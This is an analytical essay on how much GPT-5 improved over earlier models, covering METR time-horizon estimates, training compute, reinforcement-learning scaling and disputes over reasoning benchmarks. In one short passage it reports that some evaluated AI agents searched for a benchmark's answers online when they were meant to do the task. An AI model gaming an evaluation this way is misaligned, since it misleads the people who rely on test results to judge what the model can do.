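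The last row shows why people could disagree so strongly about GPT-5. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, it grows about 18-fold in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but only 1.4-fold in the 3.7 months from o3. GPT-5 therefore looked like a much bigger improvement to someone comparing it with GPT-4 than to someone who had been using o3. Progress wasn't steady over the 29 months, since much of the gain came with the first reasoning models, but the average rate was about the same from either starting point.

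The 9 seconds for GPT-3 is the least certain of these figures. OpenAI no longer offered the original model, so Kwa and colleagues tested davinci-002, which OpenAI advertised as equivalent. The result also depends heavily on 66 very short, single-step tasks. Models' success rates drop suddenly between these and the longer tasks, so some of the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4 may come from how METR combined the two kinds of task.

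### A wide range and a later revision

METR's range for GPT-5's time horizon, about 1 hour to 4.5 hours, matters much less for a comparison with GPT-4 than for one with o3. With GPT-4 fixed at 5 minutes, a true value of 1 hour for GPT-5 would mean a doubling every 8.1 months, and 4.5 hours would mean one every 5.0 months. With o3 fixed at 94 minutes, the same range runs from a decline to a doubling every 2.4 months. The figure for o3 was uncertain too. Kwa and colleagues put it at around 110 minutes in their summary, and from that starting point the time horizon would take almost a year to double.

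These calculations exaggerate the uncertainty because they vary one model's figure and hold the other fixed. All the models attempt much the same tasks, so an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's time horizon. Kwa and colleagues therefore trusted the trend more than any single model's value.

METR (2026) published revised estimates in January 2026, after adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and changing 53. This brought the total to 228 and raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Most of the tasks it changed or removed were confusing, easy to cheat on or badly scored. The ranges below are in brackets.

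| Model | Original estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 9 seconds | Not tested again |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 minutes (1.6 to 6.9) |
| o3 | 94 minutes (48 to 165) | 121 minutes (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes (68 to 281) | 214 minutes (117 to 480) |

The revision reversed the comparison between the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. GPT-5's time horizon is now 61 times GPT-4's, or 5.9 doublings at 4.9 months each. If GPT-3's old figure of 9 seconds still holds, GPT-4's time horizon was 23 times GPT-3's, or 4.5 doublings at 7.5 months each. The step from o3 to GPT-5 also looks faster, at 4.5 months per doubling.

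The calculation for GPT-3 mixes results from two sets of tasks. METR does the same for its long-run trend, which still shows a doubling about every 196 days, but mixing is less reliable for measuring a single step. METR suspects that the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so some of the change may come from which tasks it added. Each revised figure in the table still falls within the original range.

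Two months later, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve, which lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. Even if the correction cut GPT-5's time horizon by the full 20% and left GPT-4's unchanged, GPT-5's would still be 49 times as long. In the same analysis, METR found that human timings are very noisy, with 80% of individual attempts falling within about a factor of three of a task's true length. This noise mattered mostly for models released after GPT-5, whose time horizons were close to the length of the longest tasks in the set.

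METR's measurements don't support the claim that GPT-5 was a much smaller step than GPT-4. The two steps were close in the original figures, and GPT-5's was probably larger in the revised ones. However, GPT-3's figure is too uncertain to be confident which step was larger.

### Wildeford's forecast

Peter Wildeford based his claim that GPT-5 was on trend partly on a forecast. He says his model predicted that METR would find a time horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% range from 1.4 to 4.4 hours. METR found 2 hours 17 minutes, about a fifth less than his central figure and well inside his range.

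Wildeford's forecast was easy to meet, though. The bottom of his range was 84 minutes, less than METR had already measured for o3, so the forecast would have been correct even if GPT-5 had scored slightly lower than o3.

His central figure is more informative. To get from o3's 94 minutes to 2 hours 54 minutes in 3.7 months, the time horizon would have to double every 4.2 months. That is close to the recent pace in METR's original data, which showed a doubling every 109 days, or about three and a half months, since the start of 2024. It was accurate to call GPT-5 "on trend" in August 2025, but its first result fits the seven-month trend since 2019 better than the faster recent one, which it falls somewhat below.

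The revised figures are closer to Wildeford's prediction. They put GPT-5's time horizon at 1.77 times o3's, and he had in effect predicted 1.85 times. They also show a faster recent trend, with time horizons doubling every 89 days since the start of 2024, so GPT-5 is still below the trend.

### What each starting point can show

Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4 is the best way to answer Wilkins's question, because it covers a whole generation and measurement errors matter less over such a long period. But it is a poor way to detect a recent slowdown. If progress had stopped completely after o3, in the spring of 2025, and GPT-5 had also scored 94 minutes, its time horizon would still have been 19 times GPT-4's. That is a doubling every 6.9 months, which would have looked normal.

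Measuring from o3 does test that claim, and it shows subscribers what they gained by switching. But the comparison covers less than four months, and METR's ranges for the two models overlap heavily. One release was too little to establish whether progress had slowed, and the releases that followed were much better evidence.

For a free user, the natural starting point is GPT-4o. In its original tests, METR measured GPT-4o's time horizon at about 9 minutes. GPT-5's reasoning model had one roughly 15 times as long, but few free users ever used that model.

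Comparing GPT-5 with rival models is useful to someone choosing what to buy, but it measures OpenAI's lead over its competitors, not the pace of the whole field. Grok 4's original time horizon was 109 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.1's was 114. GPT-5's was about a quarter longer than Grok 4's and a fifth longer than Claude's.

Obsolete suggests GPT-3.5 as another baseline, because most people who remember GPT-4 as astonishing had been using ChatGPT with GPT-3.5. METR put GPT-3.5's time horizon at 36 seconds, so GPT-4 was about an eightfold improvement for those users. By this measure, GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 by a factor about three times as large, yet it impressed people far less.

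### Why equal ratios may not matter equally

Counting doublings treats a move from 9 seconds to 18 as equal to a move from one hour to two. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, checked that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* by reanalysing METR's results for 26 AI models. They estimated how hard each task was for the models and compared that with how long the task took people.

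Longer tasks were generally harder, but difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 starts within that range, at 5 minutes, and the increase from 5 minutes to 30 accounts for 2.6 of the 4.8 doublings between the two models.

Another of Nguyen and Fithian's results mostly removes the objection that this makes the step to GPT-5 less impressive. They gave each AI model an ability score that didn't depend on converting difficulty into minutes, and after rescaling, those scores were almost identical to METR's published time horizons. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. That is roughly true over the whole set of tasks, so the method still measures ability well. Equal ratios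 in METR's figures probably represent roughly equal gains in ability, even if a figure such as 4 minutes isn't an accurate length of task.

Equal gains in ability can differ in value to different users. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers. The first checks the AI's code every few hours of work and wants fewer mistakes in each batch. She will eventually have little left to gain, because her success rate can't go above 100%. The second wants to hand over longer and longer tasks, so every doubling in the length of task the AI can handle is useful to him. Most people who tried GPT-5 in August 2025 were more like the first engineer, because they asked short questions that GPT-4o or o3 often already answered well.

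Obsolete makes a similar point about the past. Models that could follow instructions without examples made ChatGPT possible. The tasks involved take a person only seconds or minutes, but being able to do them turned language models from a tool for developers into something anyone could use. GPT-5's doublings came on tasks that take hours, so the main people to notice were programmers with work that long to hand over.

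## Whether GPT-5 tested the value of more computing power

Marcus called GPT-5 the icon of the attempt to reach AGI by scaling, and said the attempt had failed. But GPT-5 wasn't a fair test of scaling, which would need a model trained with far more compute than earlier ones. OpenAI probably trained it with two or three times as much compute as GPT-4, and less than it had used for GPT-4.5 six months earlier. GPT-5's modest gains are therefore poor evidence about what a much larger training run would achieve. Critics can reasonably reply that OpenAI could have built on its largest model and decided not to.

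### How much compute each model took

OpenAI doesn't publish these figures, so outsiders work them out from leaks and indirect signs. For GPT-4 they can do it in two ways that agree, as the blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, explains. One way is to count the arithmetic. Training takes about six operations for each token and each active parameter, meaning an internal number that the model uses in processing that token. Unofficial reports gave GPT-4 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens:

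6 × (2.8 × 10¹¹) × (1.3 × 10¹³) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The other way to estimate training compute is to count the hardware. If 25,000 chips ran for 90 days at a third of their top speed, they did about 2.0 × 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵.

GPT-4.5's training compute is harder to estimate. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 is about three times as fast as the chips that trained GPT-4, so at the same efficiency those ranges give a total of 1 × 10²⁶ to 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The figure most people use, ten times GPT-4's compute, falls in the middle of that range.

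An older list from Epoch AI has only 6.4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4.5, but the chip count is better evidence. Epoch AI got its number by working backwards from benchmark scores, a method that was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average when tried on models whose compute was known. The method is also circular here, because a huge model that did badly for its size would look like a smaller model that did well. The estimate therefore can't show whether GPT-4.5's performance justified its compute.

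Epoch AI's median estimate of GPT-5's training compute is about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and it thinks the true figure is likely below 10²⁶. Benchmark scores don't help estimate the training compute of reasoning models, because the extra reasoning raises scores without any extra pretraining. Price and speed give some idea of a model's size, since bigger models cost more to run and generate text more slowly. Wildeford concluded from GPT-5's speed that OpenAI had built it on something like GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, not GPT-4.5. To take an invented example, if GPT-5 had 100 billion active parameters and was trained on 80 trillion tokens, pretraining would have taken 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with reinforcement learning adding to that. Quite different combinations of parameters and tokens would give the same figure.

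| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ | One seventieth |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 1 to 4.4 × 10²⁶ | 5 to 21 times |
| GPT-5 | About 5 × 10²⁵, likely under 10²⁶ | 2.4 times, likely under 5 |
| A hundredfold step from GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁷ | 100 times |

The numbers are rough, but only a large error would change the conclusion. Even at 10²⁶ FLOP, GPT-5 would have had a twentieth of the compute needed to follow the old pattern.

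### What a hundredfold step would have needed

OpenAI couldn't have kept to that pattern in 2025. GPT-4 used 25,000 chips, so a hundredfold increase would have required more than 800,000 H100s running for about three months, even with each H100 doing the work of three of the older chips. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of the year. He thought a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about half the full hundredfold step, would take at least 200,000 of them and probably more.

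He said that tying up that many chips for three months "would be pretty irresponsible" because OpenAI needed them to answer users' questions and run experiments. By one estimate, answering questions took 44% of its computing power. Few single sites were large enough for such a run, so most companies would have had to spread it over several data centres, which is less efficient.

The hardware was growing quickly, though. By December 2025, the world's largest data centre could have done more than 20 training runs the size of GPT-4's in a month, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). At that rate, a run using 100 times as much computing as GPT-4's would take just under five months. Lee expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027, which would cut the time for the larger run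 to less than two weeks.

People who expected GPT-5 to be a hundredfold scale-up in the summer of 2025 were a couple of years too early. Josh You estimated that releasing a model a hundred times larger every two years would require computing capacity to grow tenfold every year, which he called unrealistic. Releasing one every three years might be possible, but would still require nearly fivefold growth each year.

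### Why a smaller model was the better buy

A shortage of chips explains why OpenAI didn't train GPT-5 with 100 times as much compute as GPT-4, but not why it used less than it had for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less because post-training had suddenly become a much better use of money.

Before reasoning models, a developer might have spent $200 million on pretraining a model like GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training it. Epoch AI estimates that with the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training gets the same performance from a model that cost only $20 million to pretrain. The total falls from $202 million to $22 million. These sums are illustrative, and Epoch AI based its estimate of a tenfold saving in pretraining on limited data. The saving also varies by benchmark.

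Epoch AI judged that tripling post-training compute was now at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Tripling a $2 million post-training budget costs another $4 million, while tripling a $200 million pretraining budget costs another $400 million. A company would therefore choose to triple post-training compute even if pretraining still worked as well as it always had.

All of this concerns the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on computing for research was rising, from roughly $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5, counting experiments. OpenAI may also have used a larger model to write training text for a smaller one, in which case some of the larger model's compute arguably belongs in the smaller one's total. The scaling law covers only a model's own training run, so while these figures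 could support a complaint that OpenAI spent more than ever on research and got less for it, they are not evidence against the law.

### Why OpenAI did not give GPT-4.5 the same training

By February 2025, OpenAI had a very large pretrained model and a new kind of post-training that worked well on smaller models. Combining the two and calling the result GPT-5 would have seemed natural.

Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't have time to scale up reinforcement learning on a large model before GPT-5's launch. Reinforcement learning needs many attempts at each task, so experiments on a large model are slower and use more chips than those on a small one. Developers need many experiments because methods that work at one size may need changing at another. They also need many good tasks whose answers a program can check, and people have to design those. Post-training a smaller model until its total compute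 matched GPT-4.5's would have run into the same shortage of tasks.

OpenAI was losing customers' attention to Anthropic, whose models had been consistently better at programming. You told Transformer he believed that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a much smaller model, and that this was "a big disaster" from the company's perspective. OpenAI had been promising GPT-5 for months, and it could finish a good reasoning model built on a smaller base model by August.

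Running costs probably mattered too, although it is unclear how much. According to tmychow, GPT-4.5 was about 50 times as expensive as the small reasoning model o3-mini and did worse on some tests, and OpenAI said six weeks after releasing GPT-4.5 that it would withdraw the model. Altman's explanation was that too few people could have used another giant model. Epoch AI gives this less weight, because a company can train a small model to imitate a large one, which is called distillation, and then sell the small one cheaply. But OpenAI would have needed to finish a large model before distilling it, and it had no time to do so.

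### What GPT-4.5 showed

A critic can accept all of this and still think it supports Marcus. If pretraining at ten times GPT-4's scale had produced impressive results, OpenAI would have found the chips and the time to continue. It knew more about GPT-4.5 than anyone else, and it put its effort elsewhere. On this view, GPT-4.5 was the real test of scaling, and OpenAI built GPT-5 on a smaller model because it judged the result not good enough.

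Wildeford, who was not one of the critics, took this possibility seriously. He wrote that either OpenAI had given up GPT-4.5's ability for the sake of speed or GPT-4.5 hadn't helped as a base, but he didn't know which. The second explanation would strongly suggest that old-fashioned pretraining no longer gave sufficient returns.

OpenAI would have made the same choice whether pretraining had stopped working or still worked but cost a hundred times more for each improvement, so the choice doesn't show which was true. GPT-4.5's results are more useful. tmychow compared them with those of Meta's Llama 3 models, eight text-only models released within eight months of each other, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Because Meta built them so close together, they differ mainly in size and compute. tmychow drew a line through their benchmark scores, extended it to ten times GPT-4's compute,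 and found that GPT-4.5 was on or above the line.

This is decent evidence that pretraining hadn't fallen off its trend, but one of tmychow's readers pointed out a weakness. Post-training had improved between the Llama 3 models and GPT-4.5, and developers may have aimed more of it at the benchmarks, so some of the apparent effect of a larger training run could be due to post-training instead. The comparison also requires extrapolating the line well beyond its last point, since the largest Llama 3 model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate.

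Much better figures appeared in November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, so lower is better. Jared Kaplan, who measured the original scaling law at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, replied with Anthropic's figures. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) explains that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage, so it can be used to separate what pretraining contributed from what came afterwards. The table sets approximate losses beside scores on Anthropic's internal index of overall ability, as given in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

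| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, as expected for models with the same pretraining, yet o1 scores 15.5 points higher. o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, again with hardly any change in the loss. GPT-4.5, the only one of the four with a clearly lower loss, scores ten points higher than GPT-4o, and neither is a reasoning model. Part of that gain may come from nine months of better post-training, but the larger run seems to have produced a substantially better model.

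GPT-4.5 was also a worse investment than o1, which OpenAI had released nearly three months earlier. o1 scored 5.5 points higher without a bigger pretraining run. A customer who already had o1 could reasonably find GPT-4.5 slow, expensive and less capable, and an executive deciding where to put the next few months of work would readily have chosen o1's approach.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how good GPT-4.5 would have been as a reasoning model. If the gains from more pretraining and from reasoning training added up, it would have scored about 159, ten points above o3. GPT-5 beat o3 by about three points on Epoch AI's index, which has a similar scale. Some evidence suggests the gains would add up or more than add up. tmychow cites open-source projects in which reinforcement learning worked much better on models with more pretraining, and quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying that the whole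 reason for scaling models up was that the smaller ones "weren't smart enough" for training on human feedback.

Grok 4 complicates this argument. xAI gave it both an enormous pretraining run and reasoning training, close to the combination that OpenAI skipped, yet it performed no better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Its predecessor, Grok 3, had already used about 22 times as much compute as GPT-4 by Epoch AI's estimate, which is more than Newport's sources thought. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told Transformer that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result" while other companies worked on better algorithms. He may well be right, but the same explanation could easily be given for any large model that disappoints. Critics can reasonably cite Grok 4 as evidence that compute alone doesn't put a company ahead.

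They can also accept that the loss keeps falling as predicted but deny that this makes models much more useful. A model that has already learned from most of the world's books can keep improving at predicting forum comments without becoming any more useful. GPT-4.5's ten-point lead over GPT-4o counts against the strong version of this claim, since the index measures performance on tasks. It doesn't show that the next tenfold increase in computing power will add another ten points.

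### How far reinforcement learning could go

If OpenAI was relying on reinforcement learning, GPT-5 did test that method to some extent. Wildeford reasonably took GPT-5's ordinary gains as evidence against very fast progress from reinforcement learning. They are weaker evidence about how much the method can eventually achieve, because outsiders don't know how much more of it GPT-5 got than o3. If Epoch AI is right that OpenAI ran short of tasks and time for experiments, the obstacle was how quickly people could set up the training.

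Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, made a more pessimistic argument in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025). OpenAI's announcement of o1 included two charts showing how the model's scores on a maths contest rose, one with more reinforcement learning and the other with more computing time on each question. Ord compared the slopes and found that an improvement that took 100 times as much computing on each question took about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, or twice as many tenfold increases.

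He then used earlier estimates that a thousandfold increase in computing per question is worth about as much as a hundredfold increase in pretraining, which is one GPT generation. Doubling the three factors of ten in a thousandfold increase gives six, so a generation's worth of improvement from reinforcement learning would take a millionfold increase. That would raise the $2 million cost in Epoch AI's example to $2 trillion. A hundredfold increase in pretraining would raise its cost from $200 million to $20 billion.

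Ord says that reinforcement learning needs three times as many tenfold increases in computing power as pretraining for the same improvement, while Epoch AI says that tripling the computing power for either is about equally useful. They can't both be right about the same part of the curve, but they may be describing different parts. Epoch AI was looking at the large jump that took little computing power when developers first introduced the new methods, and Ord at the slope once those methods were in place. Both relied on very little data, and Ord's main charts cover one model on one kind of problem. Better methods could also change the slope, as they have for pretraining.

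They agree that the period of easy growth in post-training compute had to end. Epoch AI warned in September 2025 that this compute couldn't keep growing at its recent rate for much more than a year. By one estimate, developers could increase it tenfold every four months. The table applies that rate to Epoch AI's example.

| Month | Pretraining | Post-training | Total | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
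| 0 | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million | |
| 4 | $20 million | $20 million | $40 million | 1.8 times |
| 8 | $20 million | $200 million | $220 million | 5.5 times |
| 12 | $20 million | $2,000 million | $2,020 million | 9.2 times |

The first tenfold increase in post-training compute less than doubles the total cost of training. The third multiplies it by nine, and at that point post-training is as expensive to scale up as pretraining was. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, expected companies to return to pretraining when this happened. In a post that Transformer quotes, he wrote that pretraining was not dead but "waiting for reasoning to catch up to log-linear returns", meaning that each further gain requires multiplying the compute.

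tmychow had predicted the same return for other reasons. Reinforcement learning teaches particular skills, so a company whose customers want many different things has to pay for training in a very large number of fields, and training in one can make a model worse in another. Models that have had a lot of training for chat, for example, play worse chess than similar models with less. Long chains of working also cost money every time someone asks a question. Past some point it is cheaper to build a bigger model that needs fewer steps to reach the answer.

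### Whether GPT-6 went back to larger runs

Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5, but cautioned that good text and good tasks might be harder to find than it expected. A year later the forecast came true, at least for the largest version, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said that Astra came from its largest-ever training run, on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the company's first run on that many chips, and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang mentioned plans to bring 400,000 online next.

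OpenAI gave no figure in FLOP, but the number of chips is enough for a rough estimate. Nvidia's Blackwell chips can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At a third of that speed, 100,000 of them would do 7 × 10²⁴ operations a day and pass ten times GPT-4's compute in a month. In three months they would reach about 6.4 × 10²⁶, which is 30 times GPT-4's compute and 13 times the median estimate for GPT-5. Reaching a hundred times GPT-4's compute would take nearly ten months, although faster, lower-precision arithmetic could shorten that. In 2025, You had told Transformer that he didn't expect a new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027, and on these numbers he may well be right.

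Astra doesn't settle how much extra pretraining helps, because OpenAI changed several things at once. On its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". It is also unknown how much compute went into GPT-6 Sol, the version most paying users got.

In December 2026, however, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the state of the art, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and many took considerably less. These figures include reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. 10²⁶ FLOP is less than five times the compute GPT-4 used more than three years earlier, and probably less than GPT-4.5 used. For most of its models, Anthropic was therefore still doing what OpenAI had done with GPT-5, and was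 getting far better results from a similar amount of compute.

Vladimir Nesov, who commented on the post, thinks Anthropic's largest model, Fable, is an exception that used more computing power, perhaps 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. He guesses that the company's next, larger pretraining run, which it has postponed until January 2027, will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That would be about 70 times as much as GPT-4 used, and close to the increase people had expected from GPT-5.

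## Whether higher test scores meant a more useful model

Most of the evidence about how much GPT-5 improved comes from test scores, which can easily rise faster than a model's usefulness. Marcus told Newport that few companies seemed to find 2025 models much more useful than 2024 ones, but this was his impression rather than a survey result. Newport also published it within weeks of the launch, before most companies could have learned much about GPT-5.

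### Why scores can run ahead

Benchmarks and reinforcement learning both rely on checkable answers, so scores can overstate how much a model has improved at other work, as Wildeford warned. Training a model on thousands of contest problems, each with one right answer, should raise its contest scores whether or not it writes better market reports, which an expert might need an hour to evaluate.

Test questions can also leak into the training text, and Wildeford said nobody could rule out that models had memorised some answers. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, reported that people did better on the 2025 AIME, an American maths contest, than on the 2024 one, but AI models did worse. The human scores suggest that the 2025 contest was easier, and one possible reason the models did worse on it is that they had already seen the 2024 questions.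 The 2025 questions had also been public for six months by the time OpenAI reported GPT-5's score of 94.6% on them.

An AI agent with web access can look up the answers during the test. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 attempts, and used another AI to search the logs of some of them. They found behaviour that ordinary scoring rarely catches. Some agents had looked for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data, instead of doing the task. In a test of airline customer service, agents sometimes charged a flight to the wrong credit card.

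### Apple's puzzles

Writers who argued that progress had slowed also relied on two papers that seemed to show that reasoning models failed on problems much harder than, or very different from, those in their training data. If so, a high score on familiar problems would be a poor guide to how well a model would do unfamiliar work.

The Apple paper, published in June 2025, used four puzzles that could be made harder step by step, and a program checked every move. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. The other two puzzles involved swapping rows of coloured checkers and restacking blocks.

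The researchers tested OpenAI's o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller version of R1. They also compared Claude and DeepSeek with versions that didn't reason before answering. On easy puzzles, the versions without reasoning did as well or better. Reasoning helped on medium puzzles. On hard ones, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. As the puzzles neared that difficulty, the models wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their length limits. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi made hardly any difference.

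GPT-5 was still two months away, and the paper didn't test the full o3 either.

Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, so Apple had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. He also argued that the models cut their Tower of Hanoi answers short because the full lists of moves were so long. When he asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always got it right, though he ran only a few trials.

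Lawsen credited Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing in the reply, and Kellogg (2025), in *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral*, quotes him as saying that he had intended "obvious satire". The reply's objection about River Crossing was still correct. Apple's revised paper uses only puzzles with fewer than six pairs, and adds that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards. The three-pair puzzle takes 11 moves to solve.

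The objection about length is weaker. Lawsen reckoned on ten tokens a move, and Claude could write up to 64,000:

| Disks | Fewest moves | Tokens needed to list them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |

The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, long before they reached their output limit. Lawsen corrected an early version of this calculation and then suggested that models stop because they wrongly predict that they will reach the limit. That doesn't explain why, with eight disks, the first illegal move typically came after about 40 moves. A small, constant chance of error at each move doesn't explain it either, because an error every 40 moves or so would spoil about half of all five-disk solutions, and Claude got nearly all of those right.

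*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time removed the problem of long answers, but the model still failed at around eight disks. Two copies working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth endlessly. In the river-crossing puzzle, Gemini reliably took 100 pairs across with a boat for four. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

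Apple found a real weakness, but a narrower one than a general inability to reason. Its researchers did not let the models use programs because they wanted to know whether a model could follow the steps itself, which is reasonable in a study of reasoning. At work, anyone who needed 32,767 disk moves would write a program to generate them. Losing track after 40 steps matters more in a long job that no program can check.

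### The "mirage" paper

In his long essay after the GPT-5 launch, Marcus gave even more weight to a new paper from Arizona State University, *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on four-letter strings. The models learned two operations and wrote out each step as they applied them. One operation replaces every letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves every letter one place to the right and the last letter to the front, so APPLE becomes EAPPL.

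A model trained to apply the alphabet operation twice did it perfectly on new strings. A model trained on all the other pairings of the two operations got 0.01% of the full solutions right on the same task, and a model that had never seen the alphabet operation got none. Models trained on four-letter strings also scored zero on strings of three or five letters. The researchers concluded that written reasoning is "a brittle mirage" that disappears outside the training data.

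Marcus wrote that the team had shown this "even in the latest, greatest models", but the paper he cited contains no experiments on commercial models. Its standard model used the design of GPT-2, from 2019, with four narrow layers that held about 50,000 adjustable numbers in total. GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion, according to unofficial reports. The researchers got similar results with models of other sizes, but they trained all of those from scratch too. The only recent model in the paper is Gemini, which appears in an anecdote where it worked out that 1776 was a leap year and then called it a normal year.

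Zhao and colleagues argue that the same principles extend to large models. That may be true, but a model trained only on two operations on letters has had no chance to learn how to combine rules in general. GPT-5 was trained on an enormous variety of text, and the dispute is about how well that prepares it for new combinations.

They also found that adding a tiny amount of the missing material, about 0.015%, quickly taught the models the new task. They call this a patch, which is fair if the aim is general reasoning. But a company that sells a programming assistant could make its product much more useful by patching the tasks its customers care about, without making it any better at truly new ones.

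### What people found when they used GPT-5

Neither paper could show whether GPT-5 itself was more useful. Reports from people who tried it are better evidence, although those people disagreed. Mowshowitz warned that it was often unclear which of the GPT-5 models a reviewer had used. Developers who called the reasoning model directly avoided that problem.

Developers' verdicts were mixed too. WIRED's headline that August was "Developers Say GPT-5 Is a Mixed Bag". Programmers told the magazine that the model helped them think through a problem but wasn't much better at writing the code. The blog post *GPT-5: Initial Developer Opinions* (Leary, 2025) reported that people on the forum Hacker News liked the live coding demonstrations and the price. GPT-5 cost a twelfth as much as Claude Opus 4.1 for input and less than a seventh as much for output. Bloomberg had also reported mixed opinions on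 the first day, and Willison was among those who liked the model.

The mathematician Daniel Litt noticed no real improvement, possibly because a model that goes from 16% to 26% on FrontierMath still fails most hard problems, and a professional has to check every answer either way. Jesse Richardson, whom Wildeford calls the best election forecaster in the world, didn't find GPT-5 good at forecasting elections. On Wildeford's favourite benchmark, which tests research and analysis, GPT-5 led by less than the margin of error.

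A reader of Newport's blog with a doctorate in a very narrow field had found ChatGPT terrible at nearly everything in it. Another reader promised a huge improvement from GPT-5's reasoning model, so the specialist tried it on a puzzle from work. It produced confident nonsense and then invented references, one of which named the person who had set the puzzle. A third reader, who used o3 and Grok 4, reported more than a year of large productivity gains. These are only anecdotes, but they fit the idea that usefulness depends heavily on how much of someone's field was in a model's training data.

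Princeton's leaderboard is more systematic. GPT-5 was cheap to run but never came first in the early results, which Kapoor's team collected under *Insights*. On *CORE-Bench Hard*, an agent gets the code behind a published scientific paper and must install it, run it and answer questions about the results. The table shows each model's best run:

| Model | Papers reproduced, out of 45 | Total cost | Cost per reproduced paper |
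|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 12 | $32 | $2.65 |
| o3 (medium effort) | 11 | $120 | $10.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 23 | $412 | $17.93 |

GPT-5 was hardly better than o3 at this work, but it cost about a quarter as much. Whether the lower price makes it more useful than Claude depends on how much harm a failure does. A laboratory would choose GPT-5 if it could spot a failed attempt at once, but would pay for Claude if it had to have the paper reproduced.

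OpenAI published GPT-5's scores at high reasoning effort, while Princeton tested the model at medium effort, which may have lowered its scores. But when Kapoor and colleagues compared two effort settings for Claude models and o4-mini, more effort lowered accuracy more often than it raised it.

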